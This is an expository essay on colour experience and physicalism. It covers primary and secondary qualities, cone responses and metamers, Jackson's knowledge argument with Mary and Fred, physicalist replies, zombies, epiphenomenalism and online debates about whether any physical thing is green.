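# Colour experience and physicalism: the knowledge argument, processed features in vision, and what artificial networks show

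## Colour in a world described by physics, before 1982

Physicalism is the view that everything that exists, minds included, is physical or fixed by the physical. Colour experience is a standard difficulty for this view. A physicist can describe the light that leaves a ripe tomato, and a physiologist can follow its effects through the eye and into the brain, yet many philosophers think that such a description, however long, would omit how red looks. If they are right, physicalism is false. Others answer that colour is a quantity the visual system computes from the eye's signals, much as it computes motion, and that red seems simple and unphysical only because we have no access to that process. The dispute took its present form in 1982, but it draws on older ideas. Seventeenth-century writers on physics had already located colour in the perceiver rather than in bodies, and the study of the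 eye later showed why colour matches no simple physical property of light.

### What physicalism requires

The idea behind physicalism is ancient, since Democritus supposedly held that there is nothing but atoms and the void. But Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, two members of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, brought the word "physicalism" into philosophy only in the 1930s, as Daniel Stoljar recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001). Readers often take them to have claimed that every statement, including every statement about a mind, means the same as some statement about physical things. That is hard to believe, since "Rudolph is anxious" does not mean the same as any sentence about neurons. Later physicalists dropped this claim about meaning but still held that Rudolph's anxiety is in the end a physical condition, whatever the word "anxiety"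 means.

Physicalists' main argument is about causes, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on physicalism summarises it. Every event that has a cause has a physical cause. Human actions are events, and perceptions, beliefs and desires cause them. So perceptions, beliefs and desires are physical. For example, if a driver brakes at a red light, seeing red helped to move the driver's foot, and only physical causes move feet, then seeing red was something physical. A dualist, who thinks that minds or their properties are not physical, has to deny one of the premises or accept that the foot's movement had two complete causes.

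To explain the phrase "fixed by the physical", philosophers usually start from supervenience, a notion that Donald Davidson's paper "Mental Events" made popular in the philosophy of mind in 1970. The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. David Lewis's illustration, which Stoljar borrows, is a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or no dot at each point, so two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Supervenience requires physical duplicates to be mental duplicates, but it allows two people with somewhat different brains to have the same experience.

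The "can" in the definition covers everything that is possible, not only what the laws of nature allow. Most dualists would agree that, given those laws, brains in the same state go with the same experiences. Physicalists must also hold that no possible world, even one with different laws linking brains to minds, is a physical duplicate of ours but differs from it mentally. Physicalism would be false if such a world were possible, but ruling it out would not quite prove physicalism, because one thing can supervene on another of a different nature. In an example Stoljar takes from Kit Fine, the set whose only member is Socrates exists whenever Socrates does, although a set is not a man. Similarly, a dualist might hold that experiences are non-physical but follow necessarily from brain states. Most philosophers therefore treat supervenience as the minimum that physicalism requires.

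If anything resists this treatment, it is qualia (singular quale), the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks to the person seeing it. Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the word into philosophy in 1866, and its meaning has since drifted. Michael Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, separates four uses. In the broadest, qualia are whatever qualities a person finds on attending to what an experience is like, and it is difficult to deny that qualia in this sense exist. In 1929 C. I. Lewis applied the word to properties of sense-data, private inner pictures that some philosophers placed between the perceiver and the world. Many later writers rejected sense-data but still treated qualia as intrinsic features of an experience, independent of what the experience represents. Daniel Dennett uses the word more narrowly still, for qualities that are by definition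 non-physical, indescribable and known without possibility of error. Philosophers who deny that qualia exist often mean only that nothing fits Dennett's definition. The broad use is the fair one for an argument about physicalism, because it leaves open whether the look of red is physical.

### Shape and motion on one side, colour on the other

In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo took up colour while asking what heat is and in what sense motion causes it. Whenever he thought of a body, he wrote, he had to think of it as having some shape and size, as being in some place at some time, and as moving or at rest, but he did not have to think of it as red or white, bitter or sweet. He inferred that tastes, odours and colours are "mere names" as far as the object is concerned and exist only in consciousness, so that they would vanish if all living creatures did. He compared them to a tickle. A hand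 that passes over a marble statue and then over a living man does the same thing both times, but only the man feels a tickle, and Galileo thought it would be silly to credit the hand with a special tickling property in addition to its motion and touch.

Galileo's inference from what he could conceive is weak by itself, since one can think of a body without thinking of its electric charge, and the body may still be charged. His stronger argument was explanatory. He sketched how small particles of various shapes and speeds might produce tastes on the tongue and smells in the nose, and how rapid waves in the air produce sound. None of these explanations required the body to have a taste, smell or sound of its own. He had no such explanation for vision, which he connected with light but admitted he understood little, so his conclusion about colour rested on an analogy with the other senses.

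John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) made the division standard under the names of primary and secondary qualities. Locke's lists of primary qualities varied, even within a single chapter, from which Robert A. Wilson collects eleven in *Locke's Primary Qualities*, including solidity, extension, figure, number, texture and "motion or rest". For Locke, secondary qualities such as colour are, in the object, only powers to produce sensations in us through the primary qualities of its minute parts. He also saw that the same object could then produce different sensations in different people. A violet might produce in one person the sensation that a marigold produces in another, and neither would ever find out, because both would sort and name flowers in the same way.

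Both authors put motion on the physical side. Berkeley, who opposed the doctrine, likewise described the matter that materialists believed in as a senseless stuff with extension, figure and motion. Motion was classed this way because change of place over time is a quantity in physics, explains other things (heat and sound, in Galileo's account), and appears to be the very thing one sees when a ball rolls past. Colour had no such counterpart in the physics of the time and explained nothing in it. But the division covered only the properties of bodies, not the experiences of them. Seeing a ball move is as much an experience as seeing that it is red, and the fact that motion belongs to the ball does not explain how anyone comes to see it.

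Colour still had to be explained after Galileo denied that it belongs to bodies. *Galileo's Big Mistake*, in Scientific American, presents this denial as the step that made mathematical physics possible, and as a decision to leave consciousness outside science altogether. The first claim is plausible, but the second fits poorly with *The Assayer*, where Galileo goes straight on to propose physical mechanisms for taste, smell and hearing, though he explains only what sets off a sensation and not why it feels as it does.

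### From a spectrum to three numbers

The mechanism that Galileo lacked for vision begins in the retina. People with normal colour vision have three classes of cone, the receptors that serve colour vision, and each class is most sensitive to a different part of the spectrum: short-wave, middle-wave (M) and long-wave (L). Light is a mixture of many wavelengths in various amounts. A cone weights the amount at each wavelength by its own sensitivity there and adds up the results:

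cone response = sum, over all wavelengths, of (amount of light × sensitivity)

The result is one number. A simplified example with three lights, green, yellow and red, shows what information is lost in the addition. The example leaves out the short-wave cones because they respond very weakly to these lights.

| Light, one unit | L sensitivity | M sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Yellow | 1.0 | 0.6 |
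| Red | 0.6 | 0.1 |

One unit of yellow light gives an L response of 1.0. So do 1.25 units of green, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.0, and an eye with only L cones could not tell the two apart. An eye that also has M cones could, because the M response is 0.6 to the yellow and 1.25 to the green. But different lights can also produce the same responses in both cone types. Half a unit of green mixed with one unit of red gives an L response of 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.0 and an M response of 0.5 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.6. These are the same as the responses to one unit of pure yellow, so in the same surroundings the mixture looks the same as pure yellow light, even though it contains no yellow light.

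Metamers are physically different lights that produce the same cone responses and so look the same. Because of metamers, mixtures of three suitable lights can match any other light for a human observer, and a screen with three kinds of coloured element can show a yellow lemon. Dogs, with two cone types, need only two lights for a match. Most birds that are active by day have four cone types, and would see a difference between many lights that match for humans. Whether two lights match also depends on the sensitivities of the cones. If someone's M cones had a sensitivity to red of 0.2 instead of 0.1, their response would be 0.7 to the mixture and 0.6 to the yellow light, so the two lights would no longer match. Later stages of the visual system take differences between cone responses and allow for the lighting of the scene, but they cannot recover a difference between lights that is absent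 from the cone responses.

Metamers don't count against physicalism about experience. They are physically different lights that produce the same colour experience, and supervenience rules out only a difference in experience without any physical difference. They are a problem for the view that colour itself is in the light.

### What surface colour might be

Adam Pautz's *Colour, philosophical issues* (2009) compares four views of the colour of a surface. The first is that it is a reflectance, the proportion of light that the surface reflects at each wavelength. The second is that it is a disposition, or some other relation to perceivers. On the dispositional view, being orange means being disposed to give normal people orange experiences in normal conditions, just as being poisonous means being disposed to make them ill. The third is that it is a simple property that the surface has in addition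 to its physical ones and that cannot be analysed further. The fourth is that surfaces have no colours and only look coloured. Pautz attributes this last view to both Galileo and Locke, while Joseph Levine's *Colour and qualia* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the dispositional view to Locke. Locke's "powers" allow either reading, depending on whether a power to cause sensations counts as a colour.

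Every option faces objections. Reflectance stays the same when the lighting changes, as apparent colour roughly does, but metamers are evidence against equating it with colour. Suppose one surface reflects only yellow light and another reflects half the green and all the red. Under a lamp that gives one unit of each light they match, by the arithmetic above. If they are the same colour, then colour is not reflectance, or at least not a single exact reflectance. (If the red in the lamp is doubled, they stop matching, because the second surface now gives an L response of 1.6 and the first still gives 1.0.) Reflectance also doesn't account for how colours are related. Purple looks both reddish and bluish, whereas one shade of green doesn't look like a mixture of anything, and nothing in the reflectances corresponds to that difference.

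The dispositional view handles metamers easily, since on this view surfaces that produce the same experience have the same colour. It has trouble when perceivers disagree. Pautz imagines two species with different visual systems, where a tangerine normally looks orange to one and pure red to the other. The dispositional view implies that the tangerine is both, which many people find absurd. Someone who believes in simple colour properties can say that one species is right, but then it would be luck if any species evolved eyes that get the colours right. Denying that tangerines have any colour avoids the question of who is right, but it contradicts what everyone seems to see.

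The nature of surface colour and the nature of colour experience are separate questions, though a theory of one may constrain the other. Levine distinguishes objective from subjective colour. Someone could be certain that the red of a tomato is a reflectance, as physical as its weight, and still wonder whether the experience of seeing it is physical. The argument over physicalism and qualia is about this second question. The dispositional view makes the question more pressing, because it defines the tomato's colour in terms of the experience, and so gives a physical account of the colour only if there is a physical account of the experience. Those who deny that objects are coloured face a similar problem, because they have to explain where the apparent redness comes from. The two questions become nearly the same only for philosophers who think that an experience of red is just a state that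 represents a surface as red.

### An archangel, a Martian and a bat

Before 1982, several philosophers had already described someone who knows all the relevant physical facts but is still ignorant of an experience. C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, compared two views of chemistry and biology. Mechanists think that the behaviour of a compound follows from the arrangement and laws of its parts, while emergentists think that some of it does not. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who can also perceive the structure of atoms. If mechanism were true of chemistry, he said, the archangel could work out the structure of ammonia and the changes it would cause in the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves. But without having smelled ammonia or been told, the archangel could not work out that it has the smell it has, or even that these changes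 would come with any smell at all. The second failure is more serious, because it concerns the existence of an experience and not just its character.

In his 1958 essay *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who studies human beings and can predict all their behaviour, including what they will say about what they see and how solemnly they will stand at an armistice ceremony. The Martian has no sense of piety or compassion. Feigl asked what it lacks, alongside the older question of what a sighted person knows that someone blind from birth could not. He answered that the Martian lacks acquaintance with the feelings. Because it has never had them, it cannot imagine or share them. Feigl did not think this counted against physicalism. He identified felt experiences with events in the brain, and thought the Martian lacked a way of knowing about those events.

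In 1974, Thomas Nagel used the example of bats to argue that nobody yet understood how physicalism could be true, though he did not claim it was false. Bats find their way by sonar, a sense that humans do not have. If bats are conscious, there is something it is like for a bat to perceive a moth by sonar, and humans can neither have that experience nor imagine it from other kinds of experience. Nagel argued that learning more about the bat's nervous system does not help, because physical science progresses by describing things in ways that do not depend on a particular point of view, and what the bat's experience is like can be known only from the bat's point of view.

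According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia: The Knowledge Argument*, Broad arguably used the idea directly against physicalism. A gap in what someone can predict or imagine is first a fact about that person's knowledge, and a conclusion about what exists requires a further premise. In 1982, Frank Jackson gave an explicit argument about Mary, a scientist who knows everything physical about colour vision but has never seen a colour.

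## The case against physicalism from colour, 1982 and after

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) gave two arguments against physicalism, one of which is about Mary. The other is that nothing physical anyone could tell you captures the smell of a rose, so physicalism is false. Jackson thought this a perfectly good argument with an obviously true premise, but he admitted that it was weak as a means of persuasion because many people do not find the premise obvious.

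This direct argument moves from what physical descriptions contain to a conclusion about what the world contains. The knowledge argument starts from what a person could know. Someone like Jackson's Mary could know every physical fact about colour vision and still not know what seeing red is like. The conclusion is that physicalism is false. Jackson hoped that even readers who did not share his feeling about the rose would agree that she has something to learn. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both conclude that physics is incomplete, but an objection to one may not answer the other. Pointing out that a description of red need not itself be red offers an answer to the direct argument, but it doesn't explain what Mary learns.

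Jackson counted as physical information everything that physics, chemistry and biology can tell us and whatever follows from it. This includes the functional role of each brain state, meaning its typical causes and its effects. So a physicalist cannot object that he left out how the brain works.

### Fred's tomatoes and Mary's room

Jackson began by imagining a man called Fred, who has better colour vision than anyone else on record. Fred sorts a batch of ripe tomatoes into two groups of about equal size. If he is blindfolded while the tomatoes are shuffled, he then sorts them into the same two groups. He explains that the groups differ in colour, and he calls the colours red1 and red2. To him they are as different as yellow and blue, rather than shades of one colour. Physiologists find that his eyes separate wavelengths at the red end of the spectrum that other people's eyes do not, perhaps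 because he has an extra type of cone. Some lights that are metamers for everyone else look different to Fred.

Jackson thought we should accept that Fred really sees a colour that the rest of us do not. Denying it would repeat the mistake of the villagers in H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind", who refuse to believe that their visitor can see. Scientists could find out everything physical about Fred's eyes, brain, behaviour and history without learning what the extra colour is like. Jackson then supposed that Fred leaves his body to science and that surgeons transplant his visual system into someone else. People would be excited, because at last someone would know what Fred had been struggling to describe. If they had already known all about his experience, they would have no reason to be excited.

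Mary's case, unlike Fred's, needs only colours that readers have seen. She is a brilliant scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television monitor. She specialises in vision and learns everything physical that happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky. She knows which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this acts through the nervous system to make the vocal cords contract and the lungs push out air, so that a person says "The sky is blue". Jackson saw no obstacle to her learning all this without colour.

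When Mary leaves the room, or gets a colour monitor, it seems obvious that she will learn something about the world and about other people's visual experience of it. So her earlier knowledge was incomplete, even though she had all the physical information. Jackson concluded that there is more to know than the physical information, and that physicalism is false.

Broad had already made nearly the same point with an archangel and the smell of ammonia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains why Mary is more effective. A physicalist can simply insist that the archangel would work out the smell, but one who insists that Mary already knows what red looks like must also explain why she seems to find out when she leaves the room. However, this is only how it seems to the reader. Nobody has met a person with anything like Mary's knowledge, so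 the story brings out a judgement that many people share without showing that it is right.

Jackson also separated his argument from Nagel's. Nagel had stressed that humans cannot imagine a bat's experience on the basis of their own, and Jackson replied that physicalism is not a claim about what humans can imagine. If physicalism were true, anyone with all the physical information about Fred would already know what his extra colour was like, without having to imagine it. Jackson was also not complaining that other people cannot know what it is like to be Fred. The person who receives Fred's visual system does not become Fred but learns one more thing about him.

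### The premises, and Churchland's objections

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, set the argument out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Before her release, Mary "knows everything physical there is to know about other people".
2. Before her release, Mary does not know "everything there is to know about other people", since leaving the room teaches her something new about them.
3. Therefore, "there are truths about other people (and herself) which escape the physicalist story".

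The premises mention other people because Mary has had no experience of red until she leaves the room, so before then there are no facts about her own red experiences for her to know. A physicalist can agree that her brain changes when she sees a tomato. The difficulty for physicalism is that she then realises other people's experiences had a feature all along that she knew nothing about. Jackson also denied that she had merely failed to think hard enough. If she had, she could say on leaving the room that a little more logic would have told her all this before, which he found very hard to believe.

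He was replying to Paul Churchland, whose *The Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985) had restated the argument as follows. Mary knows everything about brain states but not everything about sensations, so sensations are not brain states. The inference uses Leibniz's law, that if two things are one and the same, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Churchland objected that "knows about" means different things in the two premises. In the first, knowing about brain states means having mastered the kind of sentences that fill neuroscience textbooks. In the second, knowing about sensations seems to mean having a representation of redness in some medium more basic than language, or being able to tell colours apart. Mary might well have mastered all the sentences and lack the representation, even if the sensation of red is a brain state. Someone who has studied the visual cortex but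 never seen red may know the same thing, in a different way, as someone who has seen red but never studied the cortex.

Jackson replied that this was not his argument. In his view, Mary's physical knowledge is complete before her release, but she does not know everything about brain states because she does not know about the qualia that go with them. He said his argument concerns what she knows, not the kind of knowledge it is.

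That answers Churchland's version of the objection but not the worry behind it. For Jackson's second premise to be true in the sense he needs, Mary must learn a new fact. If she only gains a new way of knowing a fact she already knew, she was not missing any facts in the room. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis had already argued that knowing what an experience is like consists of having certain abilities, and other physicalists say that Mary gains acquaintance with the experience or a new concept of it. Jackson thought that she also gains factual knowledge, but he granted that he could not prove it, calling his premises "highly plausible, though admittedly not demonstrable".

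Churchland argued that Mary might be able to imagine red before seeing it. Skilled musicians can work out from a chord's name how it would sound, even if they have never heard it, and then recognise it when someone plays it among others. Mary might likewise learn to recognise her own sensations as patterns of activity in her brain, and then identify the pattern a tomato causes the first time she sees one. The comparison is imperfect, because the musicians have already heard the separate notes and only have to combine them, whereas Mary has never seen any hue. Jackson thought imagination was irrelevant, because he claimed that Mary would not know what red is like, whatever she could imagine. He seems to dismiss imagination too quickly, since if Mary could imagine red accurately, and knew that she could, it would be odd to say that she did not know what it was like.

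Churchland's other objection was that the same reasoning would refute dualism. If minds consisted of a non-physical substance, ectoplasm, and Mary learned everything about it from lectures, she still would not know what red is like, so dualism would leave something out too. Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures could give Mary the whole physicalist story, since learning physics doesn't require seeing colour, but not the whole dualist story, which includes qualia. Lectures could tell her only some things about qualia, for example that the quale for yellow differs from the quale for blue nearly as much as white differs from black.

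The reply works if a lecture can convey every physical fact, and some physicalists deny that. They hold that the look of red is itself a physical fact, determined by the facts about neurons and molecules, and that assuming Mary knows it because she has studied those facts begs the question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers suggests reserving "physical" for the truths of microphysics, perhaps with chemistry and a few other sciences added. Mary could surely learn those in her room. Whether the argument succeeds then depends on how the remaining truths, including those about experience, relate to them.

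### From "not deducible" to "not physical"

Even if Mary learns a new truth that she could not have deduced from all the physics she knew, a further argument is needed to show that this truth is about something non-physical. Let P be the complete physical truth about the world and Q the complete truth about minds. Physicalism requires "if P, then Q" to be necessary, meaning that no possible world has P without Q. Mary's case suggests only that "if P, then Q" is not a priori, meaning that reason alone, without observation, cannot establish it. A truth can be necessary without being a priori. In Saul Kripke's well-known example, chemists had to discover that water is H2O, yet nothing with a different molecular structure would have been water, even if it looked and tasted the same. Perhaps the link between brains and experiences is also necessary but not a priori.

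According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson tried to close this gap in 1995. He considered the inference from "H2O covers most of the planet" to "water covers most of the planet". The second claim doesn't follow from the first by reason alone, but he thought this was only because the first gives too little of the physical story. If we add that H2O plays the water role, meaning that it fills the lakes and oceans, looks clear, has little taste and so on, the conclusion does follow by reason alone. In the same way, he argued, if physicalism were true, a rich enough physical description would allow Mary to deduce what people experience. Since she can't, he concluded, physicalism is false.

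Much therefore depends on whether experience is like water. The deduction about water succeeds because people pick water out by what it does. If people pick out the look of red by having the experience, and not by any role it plays, then Mary might be unable to deduce it from physics even though it is a state of the brain. Opponents of physicalism doubt that this helps physicalism, because they suspect that whatever lets people pick out red this way is also something physics leaves out.

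### Physical duplicates without experience

What Jackson called the modal argument is based on what is possible, not on what anyone knows. No set of facts about another person's body logically entails that the person feels anything. Proponents infer that there is a possible world whose inhabitants, called zombies, are physically exactly like us but have no conscious experience. They conclude that whatever we have and zombies lack is not physical, so physicalism is false. In a variant, your physical duplicate has experiences that differ from yours, so that a ripe tomato looks to them as a courgette looks to you.

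Physicalism requires at least that the mental supervene on the physical, so it is false if zombies are possible. But some people sincerely deny that they are possible, and Jackson noted that the philosopher Robert Kirk had once thought they were but later came to doubt it. Jackson preferred to start with Mary because he expected more agreement about her. He also thought that one could accept the knowledge argument without accepting that zombies are possible, and compared qualia with aesthetic qualities. Two worlds alike in every natural respect must be equally beautiful, yet beauty plausibly does not reduce to anything natural. Qualia might likewise follow necessarily from what happens in brains and still be something more.

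This possibility causes trouble for Jackson's 1986 argument that a physicalist must regard complete physical knowledge as complete knowledge. He reasoned that if it were not complete, our world would have to differ non-physically from another world with the same physical facts and nothing further to know. This assumes that there is such a world. If experiences follow necessarily from brain states, every world with our physical facts also has our experiences, so there is no such world. His defence of the knowledge argument therefore seems to need something close to the belief in zombies that he had hoped to avoid.

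### Qualia that do nothing

The causal argument for physicalism is a problem for non-physical qualia. If physical causes are enough to move the driver's foot to the brake, the look of the red light seems to play no part in it. Jackson thought people refused to admit qualia mainly because they believed qualia would have to act on the brain, and that anyone who said they did would sound like a believer in fairies. He therefore defended epiphenomenalism about qualia, the view that events in the brain cause them but that they have no physical effects. He did not extend this to all mental states, so a pain may still make you pull your hand away even if its hurtfulness does not. He also allowed that qualia may affect other mental states, which might be how people become aware of them.

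One objection to Jackson's view that qualia have no effect on behaviour is that people avoid pain because it hurts. Jackson replied that events in the brain might produce both the hurt and the avoidance, just as a film and projector produce both the image of Lee Marvin's fist and the image of John Wayne's head moving after it, though the fist on the screen does not move the head. Evolution is a more serious difficulty, since natural selection favours what helps an animal survive, and qualia with no effects could not help. But evolution also produces by-products of useful traits. The weight of a polar bear's coat slows the bear down, but it comes with the warmth that helps the bear survive. Qualia might likewise be by-products of useful processes in the brain.

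It is also unclear how behaviour could be evidence of another person's qualia if qualia do not cause behaviour. Jackson replied that if *The Times* reports that Spurs won, that is good evidence that *The Telegraph* reports it too, although neither paper copies the other, because the match caused both reports. Similarly, he argued, one can reason from someone's behaviour back to the brain states that caused it, and from there to the qualia those states also cause.

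Jackson expected the complaint that qualia of this kind explain nothing and that nobody understands how they fit into the world. He answered that this is what we should expect, because evolution equipped humans to understand what matters for survival, and idle qualia do not. He imagined intelligent sea slugs on the ocean floor, some of whose philosophers are certain that slug science can in principle describe everything. His answer makes our ignorance about qualia unsurprising if they exist, but it is no evidence that they do, and it would defend almost any other idle entity just as well.

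A harder problem is that, if qualia have no physical effects, no quale causes Mary to say she has learned something when she sees her tomato, and none caused Jackson to write his paper. Their words may still be true, if the brain events that produce the words also produce qualia. But the same brain events without qualia would have produced the same words, so it is hard to see why anyone should take those words as a sign that physics has left something out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the knowledge argument's consistency with epiphenomenalism among the argument's disputed assumptions, and Jackson later concluded in *Postscript on Qualia* that the argument fails.

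### Which atoms are green?

Mary has had most of the attention since 1982, but the direct argument still has supporters. In *State your physical account of experienced color*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, Mitchell Porter pointed to the green word "Less" at the top of the page. He argued that no arrangement of point particles, however many, would be green in the way that word is if their only properties were their locations, and that the same goes for any physical theory that does not explicitly include colour. People usually answer that the green is in the brain's response, not in the screen. Porter asked them to picture that response physically, as billions of colourless atoms with waves of ions crossing the membranes of neurons, and then to say which aspect of those moving atoms is green.

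Porter saw three options: deny that anything is green, become a dualist, or change the ontology of physics, its account of what basic things and properties exist. Porter favoured a new ontology, and suggested that a conscious experience might be a single entangled quantum state, since entangled states, like experiences, are complex wholes. But Porter conceded that quantum mechanics by itself did not solve the problem.

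Porter set out the reasoning more fully in a follow-up, *One last roll of the dice*. Parts of some experiences are actually green, so if everything is physical, some physical thing is actually green. But standard physics describes the world with what Galileo called primary properties, along with more abstract quantities such as charge and spin. A collection of particles can have further properties, such as the location of its centre of mass, but these are all combinations of its members' properties, and Porter thought that no such combination amounts to being green. This argument improves on Jackson's remark about the rose because it gives a reason why a physical description should leave colour out.

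The claim that parts of experiences are green is the easiest one to doubt. A commenter called Manfred objected that Porter had confused definitions with the things they refer to. The neurons that someone uses to think about antiprotons are not antiprotons, and nobody infers that antiprotons don't exist or aren't physical. A description of green, in a textbook or in a brain, need not be green either. Another commenter cited J. J. C. Smart, who argued in 1959 that sensations are brain processes, and that having an experience of green does not mean having something green in one's head. Porter considered talk of "experiences of green" just a way of avoiding the question. Porter insisted that even in a dream or a hallucination, when there may be no green object in front of the person, there is green in the experience, and something real must have that colour.

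Manfred's point blocks the inference from a colourless description to a colourless world, but it helps less with the dream. Thoughts about antiprotons are about something that exists. If nothing is green, in the brain or outside it, a physicalist has to explain how anyone came to represent a property that nothing has.

### A dilemma about coloured objects

Neil Mehta's *A Pluralist Theory of Perception* (2024) stays neutral on physicalism. In a commentary on the book, *Three Roads from Sensory Awareness to Dualism*, Brian Cutter argues that physicalism is false whether or not anything has a colour. If some things do, he argues, the scientific description of those things leaves out colour as we see it, and physical facts alone do not seem able to give them that colour. If nothing does, he argues, physicalism has no plausible account of how we are aware of colours.

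The argument about a colourless world is the more original part. On the physicalist accounts that Cutter finds most promising, being aware of a property is roughly a matter of detecting it, which means being in a state that responds to things with the property or has the biological function of indicating them. If nothing is coloured, there are no colours to detect. A physicalist might reply that people can think of a golden mountain, though none exists, by combining gold with mountain. But colours do not seem to be built from simpler properties that a colourless world would contain. Cutter also considers an animal with an internal dial that tracks temperature. Some of its settings might stand for temperatures below absolute zero, which nothing could have, but the dial stands for temperature, rather than volume or brightness, only because its other settings respond to real temperatures. A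 mechanism like this could explain how someone is aware of one shade of blue that is missing from the world, but not how anyone could be aware of colours if they were all missing.

Cutter presents the dilemma as distinct from the usual arguments about Mary and zombies. Yet his case against physical colours, like the direct argument, rests largely on how colours seem. Physicalists who identify a tomato's colour with its reflectance will reject this case, although they still have to account for metamers and for why purple looks like a mixture. Physicalists who think that nothing is coloured can also escape the dilemma, by denying that seeing red involves being aware of a property, redness, and saying that it is just being in a certain brain state. According to Cutter, Ned Block, David Papineau and Karen Neander give up, perhaps reluctantly, the necessary link between experience and awareness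 of qualities. He finds this incredible, because it implies that someone could have an experience exactly like that of seeing a lemon without being aware of yellow.

Cutter also argues against physicalists who keep the link and explain awareness by biological function. A brain state's function depends on what such states did for one's ancestors. On this view, two people could be exactly alike now, in exactly similar surroundings, and still have different experiences because of events in the distant past. Cutter thinks it obvious that what it is like to be someone now depends only on how things are now, but he offers no argument for this, calling it "intuitive bedrock". Some physicalists accept that experience depends on history, so the argument will persuade only those who share his intuition.

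### Shapes, digits and diamonds

Other commenters replied to Porter that a whole can have properties its parts lack. pedanterrific asked why Porter had singled out colour and not shape. The word "Less" has a shape and point particles have none, but nobody thinks that written words call for a new physics. kilobug described a computer that reads magnetised particles from a disk, processes the data and puts the digits of pi on a screen, though no atom in the machine has anything to do with pi. In the discussion of *One last roll of the dice*, CronoDAS pointed out that no particle is a diamond, but carbon atoms in the right pattern make one.

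These examples refute the idea that a whole cannot have a property that all its parts lack, but Porter did not rely on that idea. He agreed that points arranged in space could make a diamond, and said that getting colour out of them would be "asking for magic". The difference seems to be that anyone who knows the positions and kinds of all the particles can work out what shape they form and whether they form a diamond, whereas nobody can see how to work out that they form an experience of green. If that is the difference, the direct argument becomes an argument about what one can deduce, and it needs the same extra step as the knowledge argument, from "not deducible" to "not physical".

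CronoDAS suggested that the deduction looks impossible only because nobody yet knows the right definition. The axioms of arithmetic do not mention even numbers, but one can define x as even if there is a whole number y such that 2 × y = x. Likewise, there should be a function that takes an arrangement of particles and returns "true" if it includes a brain experiencing green, and "false" if it does not. But a dualist can also accept this function, and say that the laws of nature make green experiences accompany the arrangements for which it returns "true". To settle the matter for physicalism, the definition would have to make clear why those arrangements are experiences of green, as the definition of "even" makes clear why 6 is even.

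### Programming a computer to see red

One commenter on Porter's post tried to explain how colour differs from shape. Graphics software gives a computer an internal representation of geometry that has nothing to do with the machine's own shape, and people who can build such a representation understand it. But a computer's "red" is only a stored number, which switches on a light, which causes a person to see red. The commenter said that we do not know how to write the procedure "seeRed()".

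Someone replied that cameras must recognise both a colour and a shape to remove red-eye from photographs, and that if this is enough to represent the shape, it should be enough to represent the colour. The answer was that the camera has no representation of colour as we experience it. This is probably true, but the same seems true of shape. Software that stores the corners of a cube does not thereby experience seeing a cube, and nobody knows how to program that experience either. The contrast is unfair to the extent that it compares a representation of shape with an experience of colour.

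It is partly fair, though. One can calculate every length and angle of the cube from the stored corners. #FF0000, the computer code for pure red, has no such connection with the look of red, and another code would have served as well. A fairer comparison would need a representation of colour with more structure. Porter accepted that colour has some structure, since it varies in hue, saturation and brightness. One can therefore describe a coloured region of the visual field as a mapping from each point of a two-dimensional area to a point in a three-dimensional space. But Porter denied that the experience is nothing more than this mapping.

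### A simulation that nobody has run

All these arguments concern what a physical account of seeing red would contain, and nobody has a complete one. If researchers simulated a living person from the molecules up, they could place that person in a lit room with a red object and ask what colour it was. If the biology were right and the simulated person still could not answer, that would be strong evidence that brains depend on something missing from known physics. If the person said "I see red", researchers could trace every step from the light to the words. Supporters of the direct argument are in effect predicting that this record, however well anyone understood it, would not explain the look of red. They may be right, but that is a confident prediction. Physicists knew the laws of electric circuits long before anyone had much idea what a computer could do, and knowing the basic physics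 of the brain may be just as poor a guide to what a brain can do.

A commenter on *One last roll of the dice* said they would take Porter's project seriously if a simulation of the brain failed, or if some laws of physics turned out to operate only in brains. Either finding would support a view like Porter's, on which conscious states take part in physics in their own right. The simulation would not test the view Jackson defended in 1982, that qualia have no physical effects. On that view, physics alone is enough to produce the words "I see red", so Jackson would have expected the simulation to succeed.

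## Physicalist replies about what Mary gains, 1983 to the present

Most physicalists agree with Jackson that Mary gains something when she leaves her room, but they deny that she learns a fact that physics leaves out. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis held that she gains abilities. Earl Conee held that she becomes acquainted with a property she already knew all about, and Brian Loar held that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Daniel Dennett thought that if she knew every physical fact, she would gain nothing. A few philosophers doubt that lectures could have taught her every physical fact.

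### Knowing how to imagine red

Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, applied the idea about abilities that Nemirow published in 1980 to the taste of Vegemite, a yeast spread. He accepted that someone who has never tasted Vegemite does not know what it is like, and that lessons in chemistry and physiology will not help. But he thought that knowing what it is like consists of having certain abilities, which people gain from a first taste. They can then recognise the taste, imagine it, and use their imagination to predict what they would do, for example whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lessons alone do not provide these abilities, just as they do not teach anyone to ride a bicycle. On this view, Mary likewise learns how to recognise, remember and imagine red. She does not learn that anything is the case, so Jackson's second premise is false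 in the sense he needed.

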